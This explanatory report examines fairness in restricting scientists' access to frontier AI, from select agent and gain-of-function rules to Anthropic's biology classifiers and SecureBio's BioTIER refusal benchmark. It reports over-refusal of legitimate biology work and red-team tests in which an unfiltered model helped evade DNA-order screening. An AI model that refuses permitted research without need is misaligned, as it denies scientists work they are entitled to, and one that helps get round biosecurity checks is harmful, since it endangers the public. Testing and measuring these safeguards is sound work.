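# Fairness and risk in unequal access to frontier AI for scientific research

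## How access to frontier AI is restricted, and what fair access could mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 a few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of them. Scientists use them to search the literature, write code, analyse data and propose hypotheses. Newer systems also work as agents. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how they break a goal into smaller tasks, run software, inspect the results and change the plan. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-open problem about which polynomial maps have a polynomial inverse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risk, says that OpenAI's o3, a model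 from 2025, did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.

Companies and governments now decide which scientists may work with frontier AI models. An access restriction is any rule or barrier that limits who can use a model or what they can use it for. Five kinds matter most in 2026: restriction by topic, by identity and purpose, by country or nationality, by price and computing power, and by keeping the model inside the company.

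### Five kinds of restriction

Topic restrictions depend on what the user asks. A developer can train a model to refuse certain subjects or add a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that scans requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put extra safeguards of this sort on new models to stop them from answering questions about weapons development. The biology filters on Claude Fable 5 are a later example. A filter that checks only the text treats a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner the same way if they type the same words. Blocking a harmless request is called a false positive.

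Other restrictions depend on who the user is. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and offered it only to selected "trusted" users, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026). Companies call this trusted access, but "verified access" is a plainer name, since users face fewer restrictions once someone has checked their identity, institution and purpose. In practice, the institution tends to matter most. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for identity checks on biological AI tools, explains that universities already vet their researchers through hiring, training, biosafety review and ethics review, so a model's host can rely on that vetting instead of guessing intent from prompts. This is sensible and takes the host little effort, but it leaves capable scientists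 without a recognised employer with nobody to vouch for them.

Rules based on country are blunter. AI companies keep lists of the countries they serve, and in September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies majority-owned by firms from unsupported regions, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Governments can impose similar restrictions through export controls, which require permission before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign persons. Under US law, "foreign persons" can include foreign citizens working in American laboratories, so these controls can affect research inside the United States.

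Price restricts access even without a formal rule. In *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, the commentator Parekh (2026) compared a 36-hour research run inside a frontier company with what a $200-a-month subscription would allow in the same time. The company's run used about 31 million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers measure and bill a model's work. The subscription reached its limit at about 3 million. At list prices, that is roughly $1,250 of computing against $125, and a single run is a small part of a research project. The gap is wider still for researchers who study AI itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) observes that research groups without industrial-scale computing can examine small models or applications but may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about the largest systems. These groups lack the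 means to use the academic freedom they formally have.

The most complete restriction is to release nothing. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported, according to Parekh's summary, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Outside scientists could not gain access to such a model through any credential or grant, while the companies' own researchers could keep using it. Alpöge, for example, works at Anthropic. Hammersley (2026) points out in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* that the Jacobian result came from a private company whose mathematicians have ready access to the most advanced models and tools, and not from a university department.

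A researcher can face several of these barriers at once. Open-weight models remove most of them, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model outside the developer's control. Any user, including an attacker, then needs only the hardware.

### Why restrict, and what it costs

Dual-use research is done for good ends, but its results or methods could also be used to cause serious harm. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out, for instance, that the knowledge behind gene therapy also bears on engineering a pathogen. In a standard example from machine learning, researchers took a tool that chemists used to make candidate molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, made it search for more toxic ones.

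How much a model adds to such dangers depends on its misuse uplift, which is how much more able a person is to cause harm with the model than without it. A model provides hardly any uplift by giving someone a fact they could easily find with a search engine. To measure uplift, researchers compare how well two groups perform the same task, one with an AI model and the other with only the internet. Building an actual weapon could break national law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so the task is usually a harmless substitute, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues describe the results up to early 2026 as mixed. Earlier studies, most of them small, found little or no effect, while a more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially. Developers have taken precautions despite this uncertainty. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025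 under stricter safeguards because its tests could not rule out a dangerous level of help, although they had not shown one either.

That kind of caution is attractive because a developer cannot take back a published model. People copy it and pass it on, so it stays available even if a danger comes to light a year later, whereas a scientist who was wrongly refused access can still get it next month. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the same argument about systems that generate new knowledge quickly, since the spread of dangerous findings could be just as irreversible. The asymmetry between releasing and refusing is real but less clear-cut than it looks, because delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example when a vaccine arrives a year late.

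Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad limits on access to AI can slow the spread of defensive tools and weaken security. Defensive research reduces harm from attacks or outbreaks, and includes work on vaccines, diagnostics, pathogen detection and repairing software flaws. It often needs the same capabilities as an attack. For example, a program that finds a flaw in a piece of software can help the owner patch it or a thief exploit it. Broad limits can also hinder ordinary research. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions models refuse, treats wrongful refusals as a burden on every scientist who relies on AI for legitimate work.

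The other major concern is who steers science. Epistemic power is control over which questions get studied, who can study them, and whose results other people believe and credit. *Equity Bias* (2026) ties this power to material conditions. It argues that communities without infrastructure, education or institutional access have little say in how AI systems develop, and so in which problems seem worth attention. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) extends the concern to the range of research that gets done. Scientists have always pursued different questions for different reasons. If large AI infrastructure becomes the normal way of doing research, work outside its owners' priorities will be slower, less visible and harder to fund, even if nobody forbids it. This effect is a forecast and has not yet been measured, but it explains why access to a research tool could matter beyond its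 users' convenience.

### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed a middle way between publishing a model and hiding it, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it remotely, under conditions. He starts from the idea that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy, and a tool that does things. A developer can therefore let people use the tool without giving them the file.

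Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered from 2020 through an online interface. OpenAI approved users, allowed some uses outright (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam) and judged those in between case by case. Shevlane calls rules like these use controls. Developers can build them into the software or the procedures around it. To prevent medical diagnosis, for example, a developer could remove medicine from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who want diagnoses. Use controls work only if users cannot retrain the model to remove them or build a copy without them, so structured access also needs controls on modification and reproduction, which are far easier to enforce when users never have the model file.

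Shevlane argues that publishing only the safe parts doesn't work for know-how, because there is no point at which a user knows enough to do good but too little to do harm. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code that produced its text, because its output was often offensive. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

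The obvious objection to structured access is that it gives power to developers, who have products to sell. Shevlane replies that open release lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives them no say over how anybody else uses it, so it is democratic only in a limited sense. He adds that wide availability doesn't always favour the weak, since handcuffs are easy to buy but still mostly help the police. These are good arguments against the belief that openness by itself equalises power, but they are much weaker as a defence of a company that sets its access rules alone. Shevlane accepts this, and writes that access decisions must be part of wider governance, such as government standards or independent bodies, if power is to be shared. Later proposals address the same concern. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, an American non-profit that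 works on nuclear and biological threats, ties the level of access to the risk of the tool and calls for security to be weighed against equitable access.

### The right to science and four standards of fairness

International law already addresses access to science. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Article 15 of the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) made a version of this right a treaty obligation. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which oversees the treaty, interpreted the right in *General comment No. 25* (2020) as covering taking part in research as well as enjoying its products, and said that everyone should have the opportunity to take part without discrimination.

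A restriction on this right must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare and be proportionate, which means that a state should choose the least restrictive measure that would work. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights places "a strict burden of justification" on limits to the content of research. A company's usage policy is not law, so it would have difficulty meeting the first condition. But the covenant binds states, which must in turn regulate companies. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, signed it in 1977 and has never ratified it. A scientist whom a model refuses can cite the covenant to argue for access, but probably cannot sue under it.

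Nor does the right settle who should come first when access is scarce or risky. Four standards of fairness give different answers.

Under equal opportunity, equally qualified researchers get equal access, whatever their nationality, wealth or employer. Who gets access then depends largely on who counts as qualified. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) notes that when the rules for sensitive data leave "qualified researchers" vague, they favour applicants with the resources to navigate a complicated process. Informal gatekeeping is also biased. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites an earlier study of scientists' replies to emailed requests, in which signs of the sender's race affected who received a paywalled article, while the sender's institution mattered more for datasets.

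Priority to need means giving access first to the research that would relieve the most suffering. In medicine, the usual guide is disease burden, the amount of illness and early death a disease causes in a population. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights likewise says that public money should go first to research where health, food and other basic needs are greatest. By this standard, a malaria group may deserve access before a better-known laboratory working on a rare cosmetic condition.

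Under a fair procedure, decisions about access follow published criteria, refusals come with reasons, and applicants can appeal. People who disagree about who deserves access can still agree on how to decide. In March 2026, CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, and the World Health Organization's Africa office held a workshop in Nairobi on AI tools for pandemic preparedness. Participants wanted decisions about who is a "trusted user" to take account of local context and to be overseen by representative and transparent bodies. Digital Rights Foundation similarly asked who defines a legitimate user of GPT-Rosalind, and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions.

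Reciprocity bases people's claims on what they have already given or stand to lose. Many frontier models were trained on scientific papers, public biobanks, open software and shared experimental data. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI systems may turn these publicly funded resources into private intellectual property. Under reciprocity, those who supplied the data have a claim to some of the benefit, and so do people who bear the risk, such as a population that would face an outbreak if the safeguards failed.

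These standards can conflict even when everyone acts in good faith. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced 50,000 new grants of free access for academic researchers, first come, first served. Suppose a chemist in Boston applies in the first hour, and an equally qualified researcher in Nigeria who studies Lassa fever, a viral disease common in West Africa, applies a day after the last grant has gone. The same rule applies to both, but the researcher working on the heavier disease burden gets nothing. If OpenAI had reserved grants for such work, she would have received one, but an equally qualified earlier applicant would have missed out.

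## What earlier limits on dangerous biology did to research

Biologists have worked under access rules for much longer than AI users have. Since the 1990s the US government has regulated which laboratories may handle dangerous microbes, and since 2011 it has debated which results scientists should publish in full and which experiments it should fund. Researchers have had time to count papers, costs and accidents under these rules, so biology is a useful guide to how restrictions affect a field.

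### Registered laboratories and cleared scientists

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a microbe collection. No law stopped a private person from owning plague bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) describes how the case led to the first rules, which Morse helped design at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Congress ordered a list of the most dangerous microbes and toxins, now known as select agents. From 1997 anyone who shipped or received one had to register with CDC, but a laboratory that only kept its old stocks did not. In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores that made 22 people ill, five of whom died. The FBI asked CDC which laboratories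 held the bacterium, and CDC's list was probably incomplete.

Two laws closed this gap in 2001 and 2002. Laboratories that possess, use or transfer a select agent must now register and accept inspections. Each laboratory decides which workers have a legitimate need for access and sends the government their names and identifying information, such as fingerprints. The Attorney General runs a security check, and CDC then grants or refuses access. The law bars people with serious criminal convictions or pending charges, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people once committed to a mental institution and anyone dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. It also bars citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. In 2001 those countries were Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. A Chinese or Russian citizen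 could still work with anthrax in an American laboratory after passing the check. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities had registered and over 13,000 people had approval.

The main study of how this affected research is by Dias, Casman and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2010). They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, leaving out reviews and other papers that the rules would not affect, and divided the counts by the research funding recorded in two federal databases. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent. The table shows their results as Morse reports them, and the cost per paper implied by those results.

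| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Implied cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000, rising to $333,000 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000, rising to $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000, rising to $59,000 |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. But an unregulated field also became about 1.5 times as expensive over the same period, and allowing for that, the extra increase is closer to fourfold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. Even these figures may overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research being funded, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal studies under high containment. If anthrax researchers moved from test-tube experiments to monkey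 studies after 2001, each paper would have cost more regardless of the rules.

Interviews do show that some of the increase came from the rules. Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists were spending research money on guards, cameras and walls, and that some said paperwork had doubled the time their work took. They had to record exact volumes even when moving drops of a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist, said clearance to enter a top-security laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months just to enter the lower-security laboratory where they would train. Her group had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany, taken from an American soldier who had died of the infection.

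Publication data show no general exodus of laboratories from the field under the select agent rules. Some prominent scientists did publicly give up select agent work, and critics have suggested that curators destroyed microbe collections to avoid registering them. But the yearly number of papers rose sharply, more institutions took part, and new authors arrived, although many soon left. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola and shrank for anthrax. The anthrax decline was in studies that did not use live, virulent bacteria, so the rules on handling those bacteria do not easily explain it. The field also received a great deal of new money after the 2001 attacks. Its growth is therefore evidence that well-funded research can survive heavy restrictions, but much weaker evidence about how a poorly funded group would fare with the same paperwork.

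The benefits are harder to measure. According to Morse, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010 and none of theft. Investigators confirmed one loss, in shipping, out of 3,412 transfers. The rules may have deterred some thefts, which these figures would not capture, but there is no comparable count from before the rules. Releases accounted for 639 of the reports, so registration did not end accidents. Many select agents also occur in nature, where someone with modest training could isolate them. The controls are therefore most useful for microbes that are hard to find outside laboratories, such as smallpox.

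Scientists mostly supported regulation in principle. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the security check as the most effective part. Many of their complaints were about paperwork and rules that treated every listed microbe alike. After an order in 2010, the government picked out 13 agents for the strictest security. It also added continuing assessment of the people who worked with them, because the anthrax in the 2001 letters had apparently come from a federal laboratory and keeping outsiders away would not have prevented that attack.

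### The two bird flu papers

Locks and background checks can control who gets vials of a dangerous virus, but not who reads a published method. This became a problem in late 2011 with H5N1 bird flu, a virus that rarely infects people but is often fatal when it does. By May 2012 it had killed 357 of 604 people with confirmed infections, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012). Two teams had found genetic changes that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had funded both teams. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to the American journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to the British journal *Nature*.

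The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel with no legal power over journals, to review the papers. The board had considered one earlier case, the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus in 2005, and had quickly supported publication (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, *Restricted Science*, 2014). This time it advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH (2011) called the advice non-binding and announced that the government was developing a secure way to share the details with people who had "a legitimate need".

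That was an early plan for verified access, and it was never carried out. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, as saying that there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to those who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on". People with a legitimate need included health officials wherever the virus circulated, so someone would have had to vet applicants in many countries and trust them all to keep the details secret. US policy gave little help, since the government barred publication of basic research only when it was classified. Flu surveillance also depends on virus samples that countries share through a World Health Organization framework, and secrecy risked offending those countries.

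In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication. The authors revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to look again. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. The majority no longer thought either paper described a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also expected the findings to help health officials recognise dangerous strains. The minority thought Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus, and that existing surveillance was too weak to make much use of the mutations soon. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

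Before the reversal, new information had reassured most members, but they also knew that nobody was ready to carry out the compromise they had first recommended. The reversal therefore does not prove that full publication was safe. Members on both sides of the vote still called a mechanism for controlled access a "critical need".

### The pause on gain-of-function research

The dispute also raised the question of whether scientists should do such experiments at all. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and much of it is harmless. The controversial experiments make a virus more deadly, more contagious or able to infect new species. Supporters say these experiments show which wild strains to watch and help scientists design vaccines. Critics fear an altered virus could escape and start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

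Flu researchers first tried self-restraint, when Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop this work on H5N1 for 60 days. They later extended the pause to a year. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes what followed. In 2014 federal laboratories reported several accidents: a shipment of live anthrax that should have been inactivated, forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and a mild flu strain contaminated with H5N1. None of these involved gain-of-function experiments, but in October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious through the air in mammals.

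The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Even important work did not qualify if it could wait for a new policy. According to press reports from December 2017, when the pause ended, NIH had stopped 21 projects and later made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. If those reports are correct, officials later considered nearly half of the stopped projects urgent.

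The health department, which oversees NIH, replaced the pause with a review of proposals that could create what it called an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Reviewers from outside the funding agency considered eight criteria. One was that the new virus should be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein considers this especially important, because studying a virus that would never arise outside the laboratory creates a danger without helping anyone prepare for a natural pandemic. Another was that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

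Epstein counts only four projects that reached the reviewers in seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of the third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition, or most of the relevant work was not being reviewed. Much depended on what officials decided to count. NIH decided, for example, that a grant supporting coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China fell outside both the pause and the later review. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the work, argued in a Senate hearing over whether it was gain-of-function research. Epstein attributes their disagreement largely to their use of different definitions.

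### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

In May 2025 Executive Order 14292 again suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and set deadlines for new rules within months. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadlines had passed without any new rules. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright and replaced all the earlier review policies, though the select agent rules remain in force.

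The two general policies on dual-use research from 2012 and 2014 covered work with 15 listed microbes and toxins. The new policy covers any biological agent and classifies experiments by what they might produce. It lists seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and a change in the species that an agent can infect. Work is "dangerous" if it aims at one of these outcomes or has a substantial risk of causing it, and could also have serious consequences for society. Work that only has the potential to do so needs a review by a single independent body, which should advise within 90 days. Lead researchers must declare in writing whether their proposals meet the definitions. They can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding if they make a false declaration or fail to notice and report dangerous results.

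New rules also bar federal funding for life sciences research in a "country of concern", and for research anywhere outside the United States by institutions or individuals on a government list. Funding for research in other countries depends on whether local oversight meets American standards. Unlike the select agent rules, these restrictions apply only to research abroad, so they do not bar foreign scientists from American laboratories.

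The broad definition can cover microbes that nobody thought to put on a list, but it makes it harder to tell which research is restricted. Researchers often adapt a human virus to mice so that they can test drugs, and this changes the species it can infect. Whether such a project is banned, reviewed or left alone depends on how someone judges its possible consequences. The Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would cause confusion. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research,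 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The policy does say that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, but researchers who risk a five-year funding ban may still avoid projects that come close to the restrictions.

Projects that officials flagged in 2025 have remained on hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July that they would stay paused until NIH issued its own requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue them in one passage and 180 in another. The earlier deadline fell on 17 November 2026, and NIH does not appear to have issued its requirements by early December. A project paused in May 2025 would by then have lost 19 months, long enough that a doctoral student or a junior researcher on a short contract could have had to find another subject.

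The 2017 review system deliberately exempted surveillance, including collecting and sequencing viruses, but later limits have also reached some of this work. In October 2026, NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned it from searching for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers objected that the ban conflicted with the network's purpose.

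### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most obvious difference is that AI use is easier to monitor than laboratory work. Inspectors can count vials and check locks, but they cannot watch every experiment. A company that keeps a frontier model on its own servers can monitor each request and cut off a user at once. It could therefore restrict a few dangerous tasks and leave the rest of a scientist's work alone, which the select agent rules could not do. The verification schemes that AI companies now offer biologists also resemble the controlled access that NIH promised in 2011. The NIH plan failed partly because no agency would run it. AI companies already run the servers, so they now control access themselves.

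Public bodies at least had to explain their decisions. The biosecurity board published its vote and the minority's reasons, and the government held two international symposia and commissioned a risk-benefit analysis before it ended the 2014 gain-of-function pause. When Congress created the select agent list, it required the rules to keep the agents available for legitimate research and education. An AI company can impose a filter overnight without doing any of this. Scientists waited three years for the 2014 pause to end. A company can remove a bad filter as quickly as it imposed it, but that helps researchers only if the company has some reason to listen to them.

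The two cases also differ in funding. Anthrax and Ebola research grew under tight controls because the government paid for much more of it at the same time. A biologist who loses access to an AI model gets no extra grant to compensate, so the growth in select agent papers is weak evidence that AI restrictions will be equally harmless. The rise in cost per paper is probably a better guide, since delays and paperwork take up researchers' time in both cases.

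The new federal policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The ban and the review apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent, so for most American scientists the policy leaves AI companies to set any limits on the design stage. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology at that stage. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed two cases in which researchers had tried to use its models for gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses.

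## The biology filters on Claude Fable 5 and its successors

Anthropic set limits of this kind on 9 June 2026, when it released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5, with all filters on, went to everyone else. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, building frontier AI models, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). At first, the biology filters caught almost every biology question. Anthropic has since let most everyday biology questions through, but much professional research remains restricted.

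### What happens to a biology request

Suppose a student asks Fable 5 how the outer shell of a virus assembles. A safety classifier scans the request. If it finds nothing restricted, Fable 5 answers as usual. If it flags the request, an older, less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the student gets a notice about the switch, which Anthropic calls a fallback. A harmful answer can also trigger the classifier, in case a dangerous request looked innocent.

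A fallback is meant to hinder attackers more than honest users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The model can still teach a student a good deal of virology, and Anthropic called its answers "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The company also keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Laboratories with unpublished or confidential data must accept this to use Fable 5.

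Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff train the classifier. They write a set of rules, called a constitution, that separates allowed from restricted content. They then create training examples from the rules, train the classifier on them and check that it still catches harmful requests. The classifier also has to withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around it. Because attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, Anthropic adds a safety margin, so the classifier also flags requests that are very likely harmless but close to the restricted ones.

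The classifier is separate from the main model's own learned refusals, and the two can perform very differently. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, describes testing an early version of OpenAI's newest model with the biology classifiers switched off. When SecureBio asked for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the model refused only 2.1% of the time. With the classifiers on, the system refused every request. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all even without classifiers. The model's own refusals matter because a jailbreak can defeat a classifier, and because companies switch classifiers off for users they trust.

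Something the user never typed can also trigger a filter. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the cybersecurity checks on Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model that Anthropic released in July 2026, cover files, search results and connected tools as well as the request. If the biology filters work the same way, an agent could trigger one halfway through a long task by downloading a virology paper. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reported that users saw sessions stop midway over harmless requests.

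### Why the first filters were so broad

Earlier Claude models had classifiers too, but these blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it went further because it had become concerned about well-resourced attackers seeking help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. To illustrate the improvement, it described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. Shell assembly is the easiest trait to predict in this work, and predicting it is much easier than designing a dangerous virus, but someone trying to design one would need the same skill.

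Anthropic measures the danger against two thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon. It passes the upper one if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treats the model as above the lower threshold and below the upper one. It calls the second judgement "much less clear" than it was for earlier models, and adds that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

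The broad filter was therefore a precaution, like the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 the year before, but it also let Anthropic launch sooner. The company says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Programmers, lawyers and mathematicians got the new model immediately, while biologists kept roughly what they already had, since Opus 4.8 was the best generally available Claude model until that day. Biologists lost nothing they had before, but fell behind colleagues in other fields and the few people who could use the new model without the filter.

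Anthropic reported at launch that its filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all topics and users, and most users never ask about biology. Because Anthropic had set most biology and chemistry requests to fall back, a molecular biologist could have triggered the filters in almost every session while the average stayed below 5%.

### The August change

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, Anthropic found about 85% fewer biology fallbacks across its products. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. Flagged requests now went to Opus 5, an improvement on Opus 4.8.

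Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. Anthropic said that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". It argued that good and bad uses are often hard to tell apart in these fields. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the microbe that the vaccine should protect against, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic also cited the US intelligence agencies' judgement, in their 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. These are good reasons to worry about the three fields, but a filter on toxin research would also have hindered the development of captopril.

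Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier flags content it was not meant to restrict. Because it was meant to restrict virology, blocking an honest virologist's harmless request doesn't count, though it is a false positive in the ordinary sense. By the company's measure, false positives could fall to zero while every virologist still got the weaker model. The 85% figure doesn't measure the effect on virologists either, because it is an average over all biology requests, and the gains went mainly to patients, students and clinicians.

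Later versions have kept the restriction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, again places the model below the upper threshold. It lists the model's weaknesses as poor original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still kept the same biology safeguards because the model was so capable in biology.

The filters also spread to cheaper models. Biology questions did not trigger fallbacks on Opus 5, because Anthropic considered it less dangerous in biology. Its successor, Opus 5.5, arrived in September with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, so a biologist who upgraded could find that the better model answered fewer questions. This may keep happening, since the filters depend on a model's capability and each generation of cheaper models is more capable than the last.

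### What BioTIER measures

Anthropic's figures come from its own tests on its own definitions. The best outside measure is SecureBio's *BioTIER*, a set of 542 prompts by 15 specialists with doctorates. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed a consensus to get in. The prompts fall into three tiers:

- **Catastrophe avoidance (249 prompts).** These seek the most dangerous information, such as how to obtain a live high-risk virus. SecureBio wants developers to remove this material from training data and refuse it to everyone except people who test the safeguards.
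- **Biomedical dual-use research (149 prompts).** These concern methods that many virologists use at work, such as isolating a virus from an environmental sample. SecureBio wants models to refuse them to the public but answer verified scientists.
- **Related biology (144 prompts).** Everyone should get an answer to these. One asks how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those left by an infection, and another asks for help with a laboratory procedure that keeps failing.

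Between April and June 2026, SecureBio ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers, without tools or follow-up questions. SecureBio counted a block by a company's filter as a refusal. For the other responses, three small AI models voted on whether the text contained the substance of what the prompt asked for. Answers with warnings counted as answers, while vague or merely related information counted as a refusal. The table shows the first results for some of the models. The first two tiers are the hazardous prompts, and a range in the last column covers a group of models with similar scores.

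| Model | Developer | Hazardous prompts refused | Permitted prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 67.2% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 45.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 5.6% | 98–100% |

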